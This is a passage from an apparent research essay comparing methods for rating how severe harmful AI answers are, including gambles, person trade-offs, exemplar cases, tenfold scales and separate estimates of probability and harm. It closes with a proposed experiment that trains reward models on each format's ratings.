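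Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a 9-point scale. Crowd workers used each method to judge how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were. The judgments were then split into two random halves to test how closely the halves agreed in ranking the terms. With equal numbers of judgments, the rank correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only about 30% as many judgments. The difference was much larger for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

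The method did less well on chatbot replies. Santhanam and Shaikh found it the quickest of their formats, at 32.5 minutes, but no more consistent than the 6-point scale.

Best-worst scores can also have a ceiling effect. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 answers contains one C, one D and 998 milder answers, and each answer appears in eight random sets of four. The chance that C and D appear in the same set is about 2.4%. If they don't, raters choose each as the most harmful in all of its sets, and both score 1.

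More comparisons among the worst answers would break this tie. *Baby Bear* (2024) develops an iterated version of best-worst scaling that produces a full ranking, and tries it on text sentiment and dialogue. It recommends a simple slider as more practical, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of items. The ranking would put D above C without showing by how much, and the slider has a fixed end.

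### Gambles and numbers of people

To measure how much worse one condition is than another, health economists often ask people to make trade-offs. In the standard gamble, people choose between living with a condition for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. The highest risk of death they would accept shows how bad they think the condition is.

The same idea works for AI answers. Suppose a developer must release one of two models. One will give a single answer like C. The other will give an answer like D with probability q, and otherwise a harmless one. A rater adjusts q until the models seem equally bad, at which point

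severity of C = q × severity of D

Under the assumed severities, q is 10,000/10,000,000, or one in 1,000. A rater who chooses q = 1/50,000 instead considers D 50,000 times as bad as C. A computer can find q by offering one gamble at a time and halving the remaining range after each choice, so the rater doesn't have to name a probability. Five choices can locate any ratio from 1 to a million within a factor of two.

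Gambles produce numbers that suit training particularly well, because expected reward also multiplies each outcome by its probability. Whitfill and Slocum use expected-utility theory, the usual basis for the standard gamble, to prove that a developer with consistent preferences over models can represent those preferences as an average of rewards. One condition is continuity, which means a small enough risk of the worst outcome is always acceptable for the sake of a better one. Someone who would rather have any number of answers like C than the slightest risk of D cannot give a value of q. A ban would express that person's view better than a large penalty.

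People often break the theory's rules. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, they have difficulty with probabilities and may dislike risk in itself. If a rater reacted to a chance of one in 10,000 as if it were one in 1,000, they would set q at one in 10,000, and D would be rated ten times too severe relative to C.

The method of asking affects the answers even when the stakes are familiar. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, cancer patients valued seven possible health states, such as a recurrence of the tumour. They gave every state a lower value on a visual analogue scale than in the standard gamble. If zero stands for death on both scales, the ratings placed these states closer to death than the gamble did. Compression could explain this, but so could patients' reluctance to gamble with their lives.

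Whitfill and Slocum mention lotteries only as an idea for future work on AI feedback, but *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested AI models on them. It compared the value a model placed on a lottery with the average value it placed on the outcomes, and found a closer match in larger models. An AI judge might therefore answer questions about lotteries more consistently than a person, but its values could still be wrong.

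Person trade-offs replace probabilities with numbers of people. A rater could decide how many separate answers like C would be as bad as one answer like D. If the rater says 1,000, the ratio is the same as from a gamble at one in 1,000, but the rater doesn't have to consider a tiny probability.

The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much health the world loses to each illness, combined comparisons with questions of this kind. According to *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*, the project surveyed more than 30,000 people about 220 health states for its 2010 round. Most questions asked which of two people was healthier. A few asked respondents to compare the benefits of life-saving and disease-prevention programmes, and the researchers used those answers to place every state on a scale from 0 (healthy) to 1 (death).

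*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* applied this method to 37,318 people, who each answered 15 comparisons and three programme questions. The weights ranged from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal injury at the neck, a ratio of about 177. Comparisons can therefore produce a wide range of severity weights when a few other questions anchor them. But for 24% of the conditions, the Japanese and global weights differed by more than a factor of two.

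The anchoring questions are the weak point. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* reports that the general public has given low-quality answers to them in web surveys, so it used the global study's anchors instead. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, avoided them by including "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared. For AI harms, that method would bring back saturation, since nearly everyone would call D worse than C.

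Health scales also show that death may not be a natural end point. Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013), in *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, had 121 people trade length of life against quality of life, with values worse than death allowed. The average for the worst state was slightly below zero, the value of death. More importantly for AI, these scales describe one person's health, so a developer has to multiply by the number of victims to place D on them.

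### Exemplar cases and conversion formulas

To make punitive damages more predictable, Sunstein and colleagues suggest that juries stop naming amounts of money. A jury could instead rank its case among preselected example cases, or rate it on a bounded scale. A formula based on a large population survey would then convert the result into dollars.

For AI answers, exemplars could range from one that is merely curt to one that leads to a pandemic. A rater would compare each new answer with the middle exemplar, then with the one halfway through the remaining exemplars above or below it, and so on. Four comparisons would place it among 15 exemplars. C and D would get different positions as long as some exemplar lay between them, and developers could add worse exemplars if too many answers landed at the top. Ratings would also depend less on the other answers in a rater's batch. Developers would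 still need to establish the exemplars' own severities, but experts could do this for 15 cases by working through careful gambles or trade-offs.

Converting bounded ratings takes even less effort, because raters keep using the same form. A developer could have a large sample of people judge 1,000 answers both on a scale from 0 to 4 and by an unbounded method, then fit a function that converts each rating to its typical severity. If answers rated 1, 2 and 3 have typical severities of 10, 300 and 5,000, the function corrects for the unequal steps between those ratings.

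A function that converts ratings to severity gives one output for each input, so it can't separate C from D if both are rated 4. If 99 of every 100 answers rated 4 resemble C and one resembles D, their average severity is 109,900. Using that average makes C look 11 times too severe and D 91 times too mild. Using the median gets C right but makes D look a thousand times too mild. A larger survey would estimate these figures more precisely, but C and D would still get the same severity.

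Averaging several people's ratings helps only a little. In the earlier group of ten raters, C averaged 3.7 and D averaged 4, because three raters saved the top score for the worst harms. A conversion function could use that difference, but it would have to turn 0.3 points into a factor of 1,000. If a single rater changed C's score from 3 to 4, its average would rise by 0.1 points and its estimated severity would rise tenfold.

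The proposal suits the punitive damages cases much better, because their ratings did not cluster at the top of the scale. Developers could use it for everyday failures and send every answer that gets the top rating to a second group of raters, who would use an unbounded method.

### Scales with tenfold steps

A short scale can cover an enormous range if each step multiplies severity by a large factor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses such a scale for nuclear accidents. Its publication *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* describes seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Events of no safety significance fall below the scale.

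A similar scale for AI answers could describe each level by its consequences. In the levels below, one death counts as 10,000 points, and D is assumed to cause a thousand deaths.

| Level | Consequence | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Annoyance or wasted time | 1 | A, curt answer |
| 1 | Small financial loss | 10 | B, wrong tax advice |
| 2 | Loss of about a month's income | 100 | |
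| 3 | Serious injury with full recovery | 1,000 | |
| 4 | One death | 10,000 | C |
| 5 | Ten deaths | 100,000 | |
| 6 | 100 deaths | 1,000,000 | |
| 7 | 1,000 deaths | 10,000,000 | D |

C and D are three levels apart, which correctly gives a factor of 1,000. The nuclear scale ends at level 7, "major accident", but this scale could continue to 10,000 deaths and beyond. The levels below 4 require value judgments, such as whether ten serious injuries are as bad as one death, which person trade-offs could help settle.

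Developers would have to convert levels into severities before averaging across answers. Otherwise, as with ranks, a model that occasionally gives lethal advice could look safer than one that always gives wrong tax advice.

When several raters judge the same answer, the opposite order, averaging before converting, works better. If three raters place C at levels 3, 4 and 5, the average level is 4, which converts to 10,000. Converting first gives 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, which average 37,000, because the rater who was one level too high has far more influence than the one who was one level too low.

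This format should take little more time than an ordinary rating. Its steps are too coarse to distinguish 1,000 deaths from 3,000, but that matters less than losing the difference between one death and 1,000. Predicting an answer's consequences is harder, because most answers that could help someone kill people never contribute to a death.

### Separate estimates of probability, people and harm

Developers can handle uncertain consequences by asking for the components of severity separately:

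expected severity = probability of harm × people affected × harm per person

| Answer | Probability | People | Harm per person | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, wrong tax advice | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C, lethal dosage advice | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| D, mass deaths | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Pathogen advice that one user in a million misuses | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

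Because a computer does the multiplication, raters don't have to feel a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one. This makes separate estimates the most promising answer to scope insensitivity. Separate estimates also let a doctor estimate the probability that a dose is lethal while ordinary raters judge how bad an injury would be. However, the formula assumes that a thousand deaths are exactly a thousand times as bad as one, which some people would reject.

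The errors multiply as well. If all three estimates are ten times too high, the result is a thousand times too high, which equals the whole difference between C and D. But other people can check and correct each estimate, which is much harder with a single overall number.

Several AI safety projects already split harm into parts, using categories instead of open-ended numbers. *Safe for Whom?* rates likelihood and severity separately, each from 1 to 7. If someone multiplied severity by likelihood, D with a negligible likelihood would get 7 × 1 = 7, while moderately harmful advice that would probably cause harm might get 3 × 5 = 15. The likelihood scale has only seven steps from negligible to virtually certain, so it can't represent a one-in-a-million risk accurately, and the severity scale stops at 7, which is too low to offset this.

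*SciHazard* (2026), a test of how models handle dangerous scientific requests, calculates

score = H × R × (E + N)/8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. E measures how easily someone could carry out the instructions, and N measures how much new risk they add, each from 1 to 4. Including N is sensible, because an answer that repeats textbook material makes a disaster only slightly more likely. But the severity of the request can change the score by at most a factor of five.

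The four-level scale that Yuan and colleagues used to grade GPT-5's failures combines likelihood and severity in one grade, and its definitions can conflict. A response counts as Negligible if harm is extremely unlikely, and as High if the worst possible harm is severe. The pathogen advice in the table fits both definitions.

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) went furthest in splitting harm into parts. Its system lists everyone a response might affect, the ways it might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each. It labels every effect by likelihood (low, medium or high), extent (minor, significant, substantial or major) and timing (immediate or delayed). For each effect, it multiplies weights for these labels and for the type of action, then adds up the results. On six sets of test prompts, it identified unsafe requests better than existing filters. Its average F1 score,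 which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with less than 0.72 for the filters.

Li and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted whether 500 prompts were labelled harmful or harmless. The fitted weights made significant, substantial and major effects count equally, and gave unlikely effects almost no weight. The system collected information about severity and then discarded it, because binary labels don't distinguish a catastrophe from a lesser harm. Even careful estimates of probability and extent will lose their value if developers fit them to such labels.

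### How the designs compare

| Design | Can it separate C from D? | Noise | Cost | Where people have used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Yes, if raters name huge imaginary sums | Labellers about 67% congruent | 6–10% more time | Ordinary chatbot answers |
| Numbers relative to a reference | Yes, if there is no upper limit | Low for text quality, unknown for severe harm | About 30% more time in one test | Chatbot replies, generated text |
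| Best-worst scaling | Order only, if they appear together | Low for words, mixed for chatbots | Similar to ratings | Chatbot replies, words |
| Gambles | Yes | High for small probabilities | About five choices per pair | Health, AI models' own preferences |
| Person trade-offs | Yes | High in web surveys | A few extra questions | Health |
| Exemplar cases | Yes, with an exemplar between them | Probably low | About four comparisons per answer | Proposed for juries |
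| Converted ratings | No, if both have the top rating | Low except near the top | One large survey | Proposed for juries |
| Tenfold scale | Yes | One level is a factor of ten | Probably similar to ratings | Nuclear accidents |
| Separate estimates | Yes, with numbers instead of categories | Errors multiply | Three judgments, some from experts | AI answers, in coarse categories |

A sensible combination would rate most answers on levels of harm that rise tenfold, with examples of each level, and reserve separate expert estimates for answers that might kill someone. Gambles and person trade-offs are too slow for routine labelling, but they could set the values of the levels. This recommendation rests mostly on reasoning and research in other fields. The methods people have tested on AI answers were mostly used to rate readability, coherence and ordinary helpfulness.

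### An experiment from rating to behaviour

A direct test would be to have people judge the same harmful answers in different formats, with a separate model trained on each set of judgments. The baseline could be the five-point scale in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study with more than 80,000 human ratings of AI answers. The scale's top category, "severe harm with potentially irreversible or highly damaging consequences", covers both C and D.

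The answers should range in severity from trivial mistakes to mass deaths, with many near the severe end. They don't need to contain real instructions, because researchers could invent chemicals and list their effects in a fictional handbook. Each answer would then have a known probability of harm and number of victims, which would give it a reference severity.

Researchers would then randomly assign raters to the five-point scale, a tenfold scale, numbers relative to a reference, payments or separate estimates. All raters should judge how bad the consequences would be, whereas the people Jiang and colleagues surveyed answered a different question in each format. Half the raters in each group should see a summary of the consequences from the handbook. Comparing the two halves would show how much severity raters miss before they choose a number.

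The experiment should give every format the same number of paid hours, because a slower format produces fewer judgments in the same time. At the speeds Santhanam and Shaikh recorded, 100 hours would allow about 180 sessions with a 6-point scale but only 140 with magnitude estimation. Some raters should see mostly mild cases and others mostly severe ones, to measure how much the ratings in each format depend on the other cases in the batch.

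The main test would use pairs of answers that nearly everyone puts in the top category of the five-point scale. If another format preserves severity, two separate groups using it should order the answers in each pair the same way, and that order should match the reference severities. If both groups ordered the answers at random, they would agree on 40 or more of 50 separate pairs in only about one in 84,000 experiments. Researchers could then check whether the rated differences in severity were also about the right size.

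Next, they would train a reward model on each set of judgments, and use each reward model to train several copies of the same small language model. The training prompts must create trade-offs between answers, since compressing the ratings hardly matters when a model can improve each answer independently. For instance, a direct style might slightly improve most answers about the invented chemicals but occasionally leave out a warning that prevents a disaster. The prompts should include enough dangerous cases for the model to learn from, and the results should weight those cases by how often they would occur in ordinary use.

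Two further groups of models would need no raters. One would train on the exact reference severities, and the other on the same severities capped at the level where the five-point scale ends. Neither set of labels contains noise, so a difference between these groups could come only from the cap.

The researchers would measure how often each model caused harm at each level of severity, the average severity of its answers, and how often it refused harmless questions. If training on exact severities produced models no safer than training on severities with a limit, developers would have little reason to pay for better ratings. If exact severities did produce safer models but none of the human rating formats came close, the limit would matter, and the remaining problem would be noise in people's judgments. Developers would have good reason to abandon the five-point scale only if another format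 reduced severe harm within the same budget without making the model refuse many more harmless questions.
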